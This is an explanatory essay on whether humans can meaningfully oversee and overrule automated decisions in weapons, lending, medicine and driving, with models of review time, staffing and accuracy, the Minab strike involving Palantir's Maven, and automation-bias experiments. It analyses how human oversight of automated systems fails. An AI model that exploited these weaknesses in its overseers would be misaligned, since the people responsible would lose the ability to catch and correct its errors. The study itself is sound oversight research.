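In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to keep people responsible for a system without giving them a veto over each of its acts. They wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase British campaigners had brought into the weapons debate in 2013. On their account, a system is under such control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon that tracks its commander's reasons holds fire if civilians walk into the target area.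 Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

Engineers can meet both conditions in advance. An emergency brake satisfies tracking if it brakes for a pedestrian and ignores a drain cover. It satisfies tracing if an engineer chose the trigger distance understanding its consequences. By the same standard, a soldier who fires whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, even though the weapon doesn't fire unless the soldier acts.

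So responsibility doesn't logically require a veto, but showing that a particular system meets the two conditions is hard. Tracking has to hold in situations nobody tested, and Matthias worried that nobody can predict what a learning system will do in them. Tracing is difficult when two hundred engineers each understand one part.

A veto alone may not make oversight effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is morally responsible if they have enough power over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. An overseer who also has the right intentions is effective. A stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option" if it doesn't work, and so does a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. Overseers can also lose control over their own actions,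 for example if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

The loan officer with 500 applications a day can block any refusal but knows nothing about most of the applications. On this account, the officer is not morally responsible for a mistake in a file they never had time to open, so the veto does not close the responsibility gap.

The argument still has some force where a person has the time and information to judge a decision. Someone who set a program's limits last year can answer for those limits, but only someone with power over the individual decision can answer for allowing it. An applicant who was refused may reasonably care more about having someone answer for that decision.

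### A judgment on one's own case

Even if someone were accountable for every decision, people might still object to having software decide about them. One objection, based on respect, is that whoever takes a life should at least understand that it is a life. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, complains that computers "mechanistically dehumanize targets" because they compare arrays of pixels with learned patterns and do not see a child or a broom. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds.

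Another version concerns individual justice and applies more easily to civilian life. A loan program treats an applicant as one of many people with similar records. The applicant may have a good explanation for missed payments, and thinks somebody should hear it before refusing the loan. Wilson and colleagues report that the philosopher Linda Eggert linked meaningful human control over weapons to problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. They see all three problems in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation.

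If the dignity argument works, it supports having a human approve each decision, not just being able to veto it. If a refusal was sent without an officer reading it, the applicant received no human judgment, even though an officer could have pulled the file. The argument may also require more than a signature. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own view alongside a machine from people who think through the machine, so that their judgment could not have the same content without it. A radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history belongs to the first group. An officer who sees only the program's summary of an applicant is probably closer to the second, and it is doubtful that this gives the applicant the human judgment they were asking for.

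The main reply is that a hearing can come after the decision. Suppose 40 of the day's 500 applicants object to the result. One officer can spend ten minutes on each of them and finish within a working day. An officer who had to sign all 500 decisions could not give anyone that much time. A right to contest decisions and have them reversed might therefore give people better human judgment than compulsory approval would, at least if they know how to ask for it.

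That reply depends on being able to undo the harm, so it fails when a weapon has killed someone or a patient has received a fatal dose. Many everyday decisions cause harm that can be only partly undone. Uber's suspended drivers could get their accounts back, but that doesn't pay the rent that came due in the meantime. The GDPR's general rule against fully automated decisions with serious effects fits the view that a human should review cases like theirs before the decision takes effect.

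The dignity argument has little bearing on emergency braking, because braking doesn't involve judging anyone's character or record. A pedestrian would be unlikely to feel disrespected because a truck stopped without a human considering the case individually.

### Cases the designers did not foresee

People may also notice things that nobody thought to program. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road in a war zone, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers guess at intent from context and behaviour. Ramos thinks AI cannot replace this judgment in close ground combat, even with more data or computing power. Others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treat such gaps as temporary. The argument from rare cases doesn't depend on who is right. It requires only that designers will fail to foresee some situations and that a person on the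 spot will sometimes see what is wrong.

But a person on the spot can be wrong too, as Ramos was. In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost their eyesight.

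Ramos had full authority over that decision, and every source of information supported the same mistake. Software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, Ramos writes, concluding that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. One officer's experience shows that a human decision can go wrong for the same reason as an automated one, because the person relies on the same bad information, but it can't show how often people catch what machines miss.

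A less demanding way to use human judgment is to send people only the difficult cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The program decides alone if the set has one member, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people are more accurate when choosing from such a set than when choosing freely.

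But the probability holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the program, and an unforeseen case may not. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual, because many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits. For example, a benefits program might decide a claim even though the income records it receives conflict with what the claimant declared. The EDPS wants systems to detect such conditions, alert a person and, where necessary, pass control to them.

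This leaves a role for a person who can step in without waiting for a prompt from the machine. But power over each decision may not be enough. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The driver could have braked at any time, but because the car had not detected the truck, there was no decision about it for the driver to overrule. To help in cases like that, an overseer has to watch the road as well as the system's decisions.

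### What an inspector can check

For a regulator, perhaps the most persuasive argument is the practical one that a veto requirement is easier to enforce than a requirement for a "suitable interface". An inspector visiting the bank can check for a veto by submitting a made-up application, waiting for the refusal to appear in the queue, pressing "block" and seeing whether the letter goes out. To check for a suitable interface, the inspector first has to decide what would make it suitable, for which staff and at what workload, and the bank can dispute those decisions for years.

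Testing whether a human can overrule every decision establishes only that the veto exists. An officer who reads every refusal and overrules none leaves the same record as one who never reads them, although only the first would have stopped a defective decision. Requiring a human to approve each decision leaves better records, since each one needs a signature, but the signatures can't show whether anyone thought about the cases.

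In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a British police force, introduced a program that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, so they could overrule the program, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed its recommendation. That alone doesn't prove they deferred to it, since the ratings may often have been right. The EDPS advises presuming that a system is automated wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and organising oversight accordingly.

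### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US weapons policy sets a flexible standard for human oversight. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

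The directive's more specific rules are close to the interface reading. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, including which actions the system will perform and which they must perform themselves. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also sets limits in advance, requiring a weapon to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise to break off or request more input from the operator.

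Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They approve the weapon, not each attack. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised defences of bases and ships against attacks that leave little time to respond. The exemption for these defences covers only "materiel" targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people. That distinction makes sense if human dignity is a reason to require human judgment.

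The directive does not say how much judgment is "appropriate". Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word "a flexible term" because no fixed level suits every case. That flexibility is sensible for weapons as different as a missile defence and an armed drone, but it gives an inspector little to check against. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguities. Outsiders can't learn much from practice either, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

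"Meaningful human control" has been no more successful as a legal standard. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, but neither phrase has an agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The UN aimed for a binding treaty by 2026, but states still disagreed over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

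A strict approval rule would be clearer, but it leaves open what counts as one decision. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones should hunt for them one by one. A person approved the attack on the formation, but nobody has judged whether the lone tank now beside a farmhouse belonged to it. A rule that a human must be able to overrule "every decision" has to specify whether that means the mission, the formation or each shot.

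Some current weapons allow a human to approve each attack. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. So a machine's ability to act alone doesn't by itself show that human approval is impracticable.

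The directive's wording may have changed since then. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition again matches the interface reading and doesn't mention a veto. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a quick revision could limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

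Some in Congress want to put the standard into law, where a department cannot revise it alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that includes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and refers to "ultimate human responsibility". This would not make the standard easier to measure. A more concrete bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require human operators to keep a means to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. An inspector could test for that, but it only lets operators stop the system, and only after they notice the behaviour.

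### Blame for the person nearest the machine

The most serious objection to a veto is that it can leave the person who holds it worse off. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that the automation had helped make those errors likely.

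A veto ensures that there is somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Ramos had chosen to authorise fire on the basis of reports from trusted soldiers. An operator with ten seconds to veto a target picked by software is in a very different position, even if an investigator can establish just as easily that the operator "could have stopped it".

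The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. If their employer also blames them for the errors they let through, they are at risk whether they override the system or follow it.

Organisations have an incentive to use human oversight to avoid blame. Ben Green, a researcher whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argued in 2022 that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Avoiding accountability is the more damaging side of humanwashing. A bank that advertises a human in the loop can mislead its customers and then blame its loan officer when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played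 a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement without explaining what the human did.

They propose asking what effect the human has on decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they regard the claim as probable humanwashing. Like Hennis's test for reviewers, this test could penalise an organisation whose system is seldom wrong.

A defender of the every-decision reading can fairly answer that Elish and Green have described sham vetoes, and that the solution is to give overseers enough time, information and protection from reprisals. The interface reading is open to the same abuse, because a company can just as easily blame a supervisor who had twelve screens and a stop button and failed to press it. In either arrangement, investigators should ask what the person could have known and done in the time they had, and how much of that depended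 on the people who designed the job.

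## What would overruling every decision take in time, staff and accuracy?

Whether overseers can prevent a harm depends partly on time, staffing and accuracy. They need time to step in before the harm is unavoidable, the organisation needs enough of them to look at every decision, and they must correct more decisions than they make worse. The figures below are illustrative unless the text cites a source.

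### Time

Call the time available T. It runs from the first sign a person could notice until the last moment at which stepping in still prevents the harm. Within it the person has to notice that something needs attention (t₁), understand it (t₂), decide (t₃) and act (t₄), and the machine has to respond (t₅). Overruling a decision works only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

T ends when the person's inaction does damage. The damage comes from a wrong decision if decisions take effect unless the person vetoes them, or from the delay if they need the person's approval first.

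A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 8 metres, which the car covers in just under 0.6 seconds, so T is 0.6 seconds.

Marc Green's *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) reviews studies of how fast drivers brake. It estimates that noticing a signal and pressing the pedal takes about 0.7 seconds for a driver who fully expects the signal, 1.25 seconds for a common signal such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. The British Highway Code's "thinking distance" of 9 metres at 30 mph works out at just under 0.7 seconds, which is about as optimistic as Green's lowest figure. Even the fastest of these drivers would be too slow here, and the brakes need further time to respond.

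Suppose the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage. A car that brakes by itself stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. A driver who expects trouble and reacts in 0.75 seconds hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h, and a surprised driver does so at 50 km/h. Confirming a prompt on a screen would hardly be quicker than pressing a pedal, so requiring the driver to approve emergency braking would defeat the purpose of automating it.

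A veto works little better. If the car brakes hard for a metal plate in the road, a surprised driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car needs another 0.2 seconds to respond. By then, the car has slowed to about 1 km/h. If the driver was expecting it, the car is still moving at 23 km/h when the veto takes effect. Vehicle rules may give drivers this power, but they can't use it soon enough to prevent most of the braking.

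The choice of example partly determines this result. If the pedestrian had been 60 metres away, T would have been about 3.5 seconds, and an attentive driver could have handled it. Emergency braking exists for cases in which the driver has run out of time, which is when a human veto is least useful.

A doctor overseeing an insulin pump has minutes to review a dose. The Spanish agency AESIA says a doctor should validate or adjust each dose the system proposes before the patient takes it, because a wrong dose could harm the patient. Suppose the patient is about to eat and can delay the meal by 15 minutes. If the doctor takes two minutes to notice the alert, four to read the patient's blood values, one to decide and one for the remaining steps, approval takes eight minutes and comes in time. At night, the doctor may take ten minutes to wake up and find the phone. Approval then takes 16 minutes,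 which is too long for a patient whose blood sugar is rising.

The workload also depends on how often the pump adjusts the dose. AESIA has in mind a pump that the patient refills with each approved dose, perhaps four times a day. Many automated pumps adjust the flow of insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor who needs eight minutes to review each adjustment could not approve them all, because the next would arrive before the review was finished.

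A bank can delay a loan refusal for days. If it holds each refusal for three working days, an officer who opens the file the next morning and needs ten minutes to review it has enough time. Baum and Laux treat review of a batch before release as real-time oversight "with latency", because they care whether someone can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes.

| | Emergency braking | Insulin dose before a meal | Loan refusal |
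|---|---|---|---|
| Person, from noticing to acting | 1.5 seconds | 7.5 minutes | About 1 working day |
| Machine's response | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 minutes | Seconds |
| Time available (T) | 0.6 seconds | 15 minutes | 3 working days |
| Can a person overrule it in time? | No | Yes, by day | Yes, if the queue is short |

For loans, the problem is the queue. The officer who can judge 48 of the day's 500 applications falls behind by 452 a day. After five working days, 2,260 files are waiting, and the officer will reach the newest in about 47 working days. Noticing then takes far longer than the three days available, although each file needs only ten minutes. A bank can therefore fail the time condition because it has too few staff, even if it has plenty of time for each decision.

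### Staff

Let n be the number of decisions a day, m the minutes a reviewer needs for each, and p the productive minutes a reviewer has in a day. The number of reviewers needed, N, is

N = n × m ÷ p

At 50,000 decisions a day, three minutes per decision and six productive hours (360 minutes) per reviewer, N is 150,000 ÷ 360, so about 417 people must be at work each day. If the system runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, the employer needs about 690 reviewers. Requiring two people to check each decision separately, as the AI Act does for most face matches, doubles both figures.

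The formula also assumes that decisions arrive evenly. A team just large enough for the average day has no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy one, so a careful employer would hire more people.

The loan program is much more manageable. To review 500 applications a day at ten minutes each, the bank needs 14 officers, which adds cost but is feasible. The pump is at the other extreme because it decides every five minutes. Even at one minute per adjustment, a single patient would take 288 of a doctor's 360 productive minutes a day.

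AESIA accepts that people often cannot intervene in every decision, but for high-risk systems its guide usually recommends that a person validate each action, even at high volume. The agency is wary of relying on reversal afterwards because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. Its example is a system for granting aid to families, where an official reviews the applications one by one. This official but non-binding guidance interprets oversight as covering every decision, which is quite reasonable for an aid office with a few hundred applications a day. At 50,000 a day, following it would mean hiring several hundred people or not using the system, and the guide gives no staffing figures to help a deployer choose.

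Most organisations that make 50,000 decisions a day will look for a way to review fewer of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests dividing the work, so that an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. This can save a great deal of review time. Suppose 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, which makes 500 errors a day, and 300 of these errors fall among the 5 per cent of cases the system is least certain about. Those cases are harder, so each takes six minutes to review.

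| What people review | Reviews a day | Minutes each | People needed | Errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 50,000 | 3 | 417 | 500 |
| A random 2% | 1,000 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| The least certain 5% | 2,500 | 6 | 42 | 300 |

Random sampling is nearly useless for protecting individuals, because reviewers never see 490 of the 500 errors. But it is useful for estimating how often the system is wrong. If reviewers recognise the errors they see, ten errors in a sample of 1,000 imply a true error rate between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, and a jump to 30 in the next day's sample would be a good reason to stop the system.

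Reviewing uncertain cases protects far more people with a tenth of the staff, but it depends on the system being uncertain when it is wrong. The system was confident in the 200 errors that remain. If conditions change and it makes more confident errors, the reviewers' queue will look the same. Checking a random 1 per cent of the confident decisions as well would reveal this, and would bring the total staff to only 46 people. Someone who insists on power over every decision can still object that 47,000 people a day get a decision nobody has looked at.

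### Accuracy

Even with enough time and staff, reviewers can make the results worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases, and describes reducing the risks from human intervention as part of good oversight.

Let e be the system's error rate, meaning the share of its decisions that are wrong. Let d be the share of those errors that the human corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the human wrongly overturns. Without review, the share of wrong final decisions is e. With review it is e(1 − d), the errors the human missed, plus (1 − e)f, the errors the human added. If both kinds of error cost the same, overruling helps only if

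e × d > (1 − e) × f

If a system is wrong once in a thousand decisions (e = 0.001) and reviewers correct 70 per cent of its errors (d = 0.7), the left side is 0.0007. Dividing by 0.999 shows that f must stay below about 0.07 per cent. A reviewer may therefore wrongly overturn no more than about one correct decision in 1,400, which is a very demanding standard for someone who reviews decisions all day.

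The table applies the condition to 50,000 decisions, on the assumption that reviewers correct 70 per cent of errors and overturn 1 per cent of correct decisions.

| System's error rate (e) | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review | Highest f at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 515 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 500 | 645 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,950 | 7.8% |
| 30% | 15,000 | 4,850 | 30% |

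The same reviewers multiply an excellent system's errors by ten but remove two-thirds of a poor system's errors. This is because the excellent system makes few errors that they can correct and nearly 50,000 correct decisions that they can wrongly overrule.

This also strengthens the case for sending people only the uncertain cases. In the staffing example, 300 of the 2,500 uncertain cases were wrong, an error rate of 12 per cent, so reviewers could wrongly overturn up to about 9.5 per cent of the correct ones and still reduce the total number of errors. At the 1 per cent assumed in the table, they would cut the day's errors from 500 to 312. If they reviewed all 50,000 cases, errors would rise to 645 and review would cost ten times as much. People probably make more mistakes on uncertain cases too, but they could make many more before the advantage disappeared.

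Both d and f can vary for the same person. Reviewers told to overrule only when they are sure will spoil fewer correct decisions but miss more errors. Someone who accepts everything has a d and an f of zero. Rushing a reviewer may well make both worse, so an employer who cuts m to save staff cannot assume that d will stay the same. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors people catch in practice, and the 0.7 used here is only an assumption.

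The error rate can also be hard to know. A bank learns which of its loans went unpaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. So it could misjudge e for refusals, which are the decisions a human veto is meant to correct.

#### When one mistake is worse than the other

The two kinds of mistake seldom cost the same. Let C₁ be the cost of a system error that the human fails to correct, and C₂ the cost of wrongly overturning a correct decision. Overruling then helps if

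e × d × C₁ > (1 − e) × f × C₂

If k is the ratio C₁ ÷ C₂, the highest tolerable f is k × e × d ÷ (1 − e). For the system that errs once in a thousand decisions, raising k from 1 to 100 raises this limit from 0.07 per cent to 7 per cent. k is roughly that high when a tenfold overdose could kill a patient and querying a correct dose would only inconvenience them. Human review is then worth having even if the system rarely errs and the doctor is quick to query correct doses.

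But if k is above 999, blocking every output would do less harm than letting them all through unreviewed. Anyone who defends a human veto by pointing to the risk of catastrophe should therefore check whether that risk supports a veto or supports not using the system for that purpose at all.

Emergency braking has the opposite imbalance. Needless braking usually causes a jolt and sometimes a collision from behind, while someone may die if the driver cancels braking that was needed. With a k of one-hundredth, and the same e and d, the driver may wrongly cancel no more than about one in 143,000 justified interventions. This supports making the override hard to trigger by accident, and it adds to the argument from time.

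Reviewers must also be paid. At €40 an hour, a three-minute review costs €2. If the system errs once in a thousand decisions and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, the bank pays about €2,860 for each error corrected, even if the reviewer never overturns a correct decision. That may be worth paying for a refused mortgage, but for a refused €200 overdraft it would be cheaper to make complaining easy and compensate people generously. A fundamental right can't be priced this way, but the organisation that pays the reviewers will make this calculation whether or not the law provides for it.

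### A thousand targets in a day

Air strikes seem to be the strongest case for human approval. A mistaken strike can kill a building full of people, while wrongly rejecting a valid target often only delays the strike until someone has checked again. C₁ is enormous, so a high rate of unnecessary rejections would be tolerable.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven, made by the American company Palantir, merges satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture. Commanders can use it to produce a ranked list of targets, choose the unit and munitions for each, and order the strike from the same screen, according to *AI Plays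 Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

This was nominally an approval arrangement. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone issues a strike order. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for this review is "exceedingly small".

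No public account gives the number of reviewers, the minutes they spent on each target, or the share of Maven's recommendations they rejected. Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, since many people can work in parallel and may have checked some targets before the war began. The published facts are compatible with either 30 minutes or three minutes of one person's attention per target. With six productive hours per reviewer, the staffing formula gives 84 reviewers for 30-minute reviews and nine for three-minute reviews.

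A strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the most detailed account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017 and satellite images from 2018 showed playground markings. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

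According to those officials, Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra checks. Some users expected the software to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why. The team at US Central Command responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If the one remaining person had tried to check 1,000 targets in six productive hours, each target would have got 22 seconds. Ten people could have given each about three and a half minutes, which might be enough to look the place up on Google Maps, where the school appeared.

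The time pressure was largely the planners' choice. They set T when they decided how many targets to strike and how soon, whereas physics sets it in the braking example. A school building does not move, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this site had to be hit on the first day.

More time alone would not have been enough, though. A reviewer who saw only the record in the main database would have approved the school as readily after an hour as after a minute. The value of approval in the accuracy condition is e × d × C₁, so approval prevents almost no errors if d is close to zero, however terrible a missed error is. For errors in the shared data, d depends on whether reviewers have another source to check against and the time to use it.

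Officials have given different accounts of the software's part in this. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed "human error in wartime", as Klare notes. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on Maven among several failures, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Both accounts can be true, because relying too much on software is a human error that the software makes possible.

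Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". But Torpey cites a person familiar with the work who said that, after the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. If these features work, they would raise d without adding reviewers.

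Klare reports that Maven had included Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since late 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the Pentagon had refused safeguards against using the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (Fortune, 2026). A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered this case if an officer approved the target. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026).

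David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final call on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is plausible, but it does not establish how long the person had or what they could see. Torpey reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check that it was hitting a military target, and that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

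Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. A military that doesn't investigate its strikes cannot estimate how often its targets are wrong or how many of those errors its reviewers catch, so it cannot tell whether the reviewers' approval protects anyone.

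## Do people who can overrule a machine catch its errors?

People who can overrule a machine sometimes catch its errors, and how often depends heavily on the task. In four medical experiments, people had the final say over an AI system, or what they believed was one. They gave the right answer in between about a fifth and two-thirds of the cases it got wrong. Some of the experiments deliberately included far more machine errors than a clinic would see, so their results are better evidence of why people miss errors than of how many they miss at work.

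Automation bias takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, according to the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring. A veto can only help with errors of commission, which is why it did not help in the 2016 Tesla crash.

### Wrong advice and missing advice in medicine

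In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment on errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. In this small sample, the readers found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without prompts, but only 39 per cent when they read with them.

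False alarms mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. But each experience group made only 30 such readings per condition, too few to show that false alarms don't affect experts.

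*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong. The 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists did so 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that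 published the experiment.

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each check 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with a real AI system's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent alone and 96.4 per cent with the AI. They made 290 errors in the 8,000 aided readings. The researchers attributed 132 of these, or 45.5 per cent, to automation bias, because the clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

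That percentage makes the clinicians look worse than they were. They reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of the readings the AI got wrong, and went wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of those it got right. By overruling the AI, they reduced errors to fewer than 4 per cent of readings. The AI alone would have made errors in about 9 per cent, and the clinicians alone in 13 per cent.

The count of 132 probably also includes some ordinary inconsistency. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one on a scan where the AI was wrong, which they can't have done by following it. Even allowing for this, the AI did some harm. On the scans it got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 77 per cent alone to 67 per cent with its advice. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

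| Task | People | Right when the AI was wrong | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn knee ligaments | 40 clinicians | 67% | 77% on the same scans without AI |
| Mammograms with a wrong category suggested | 27 radiologists | 20%, 25% and 45.5%, by rising experience | About 80% when the suggestion was right |
| Cancers that the AI missed | 10 screening readers | 39% | 71% on the same cases without AI |
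| Falsely marked aneurysms | 9 readers | 23%, 47% and 63%, by rising experience | 63%, 60% and 63% without AI |

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The AI Act requires two people to "separately" confirm a face match. If the second officer sees the first officer's verdict, it can influence them in the same way, which makes the second check much less useful.

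### Watching a machine that is usually right

A radiologist looks at every scan, but someone who supervises an automatic process may have nothing to do for hours. Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the source of the remark about an "impossible task", is mostly about such supervisors. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, after long periods without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

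Attention also fades quickly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer jump round a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

A machine's reliability can make this worse. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two manual tasks in a flight simulation while automation watched the engine gauges. People detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Those in the constant group had reasonably learned that they could usually leave the gauges alone.

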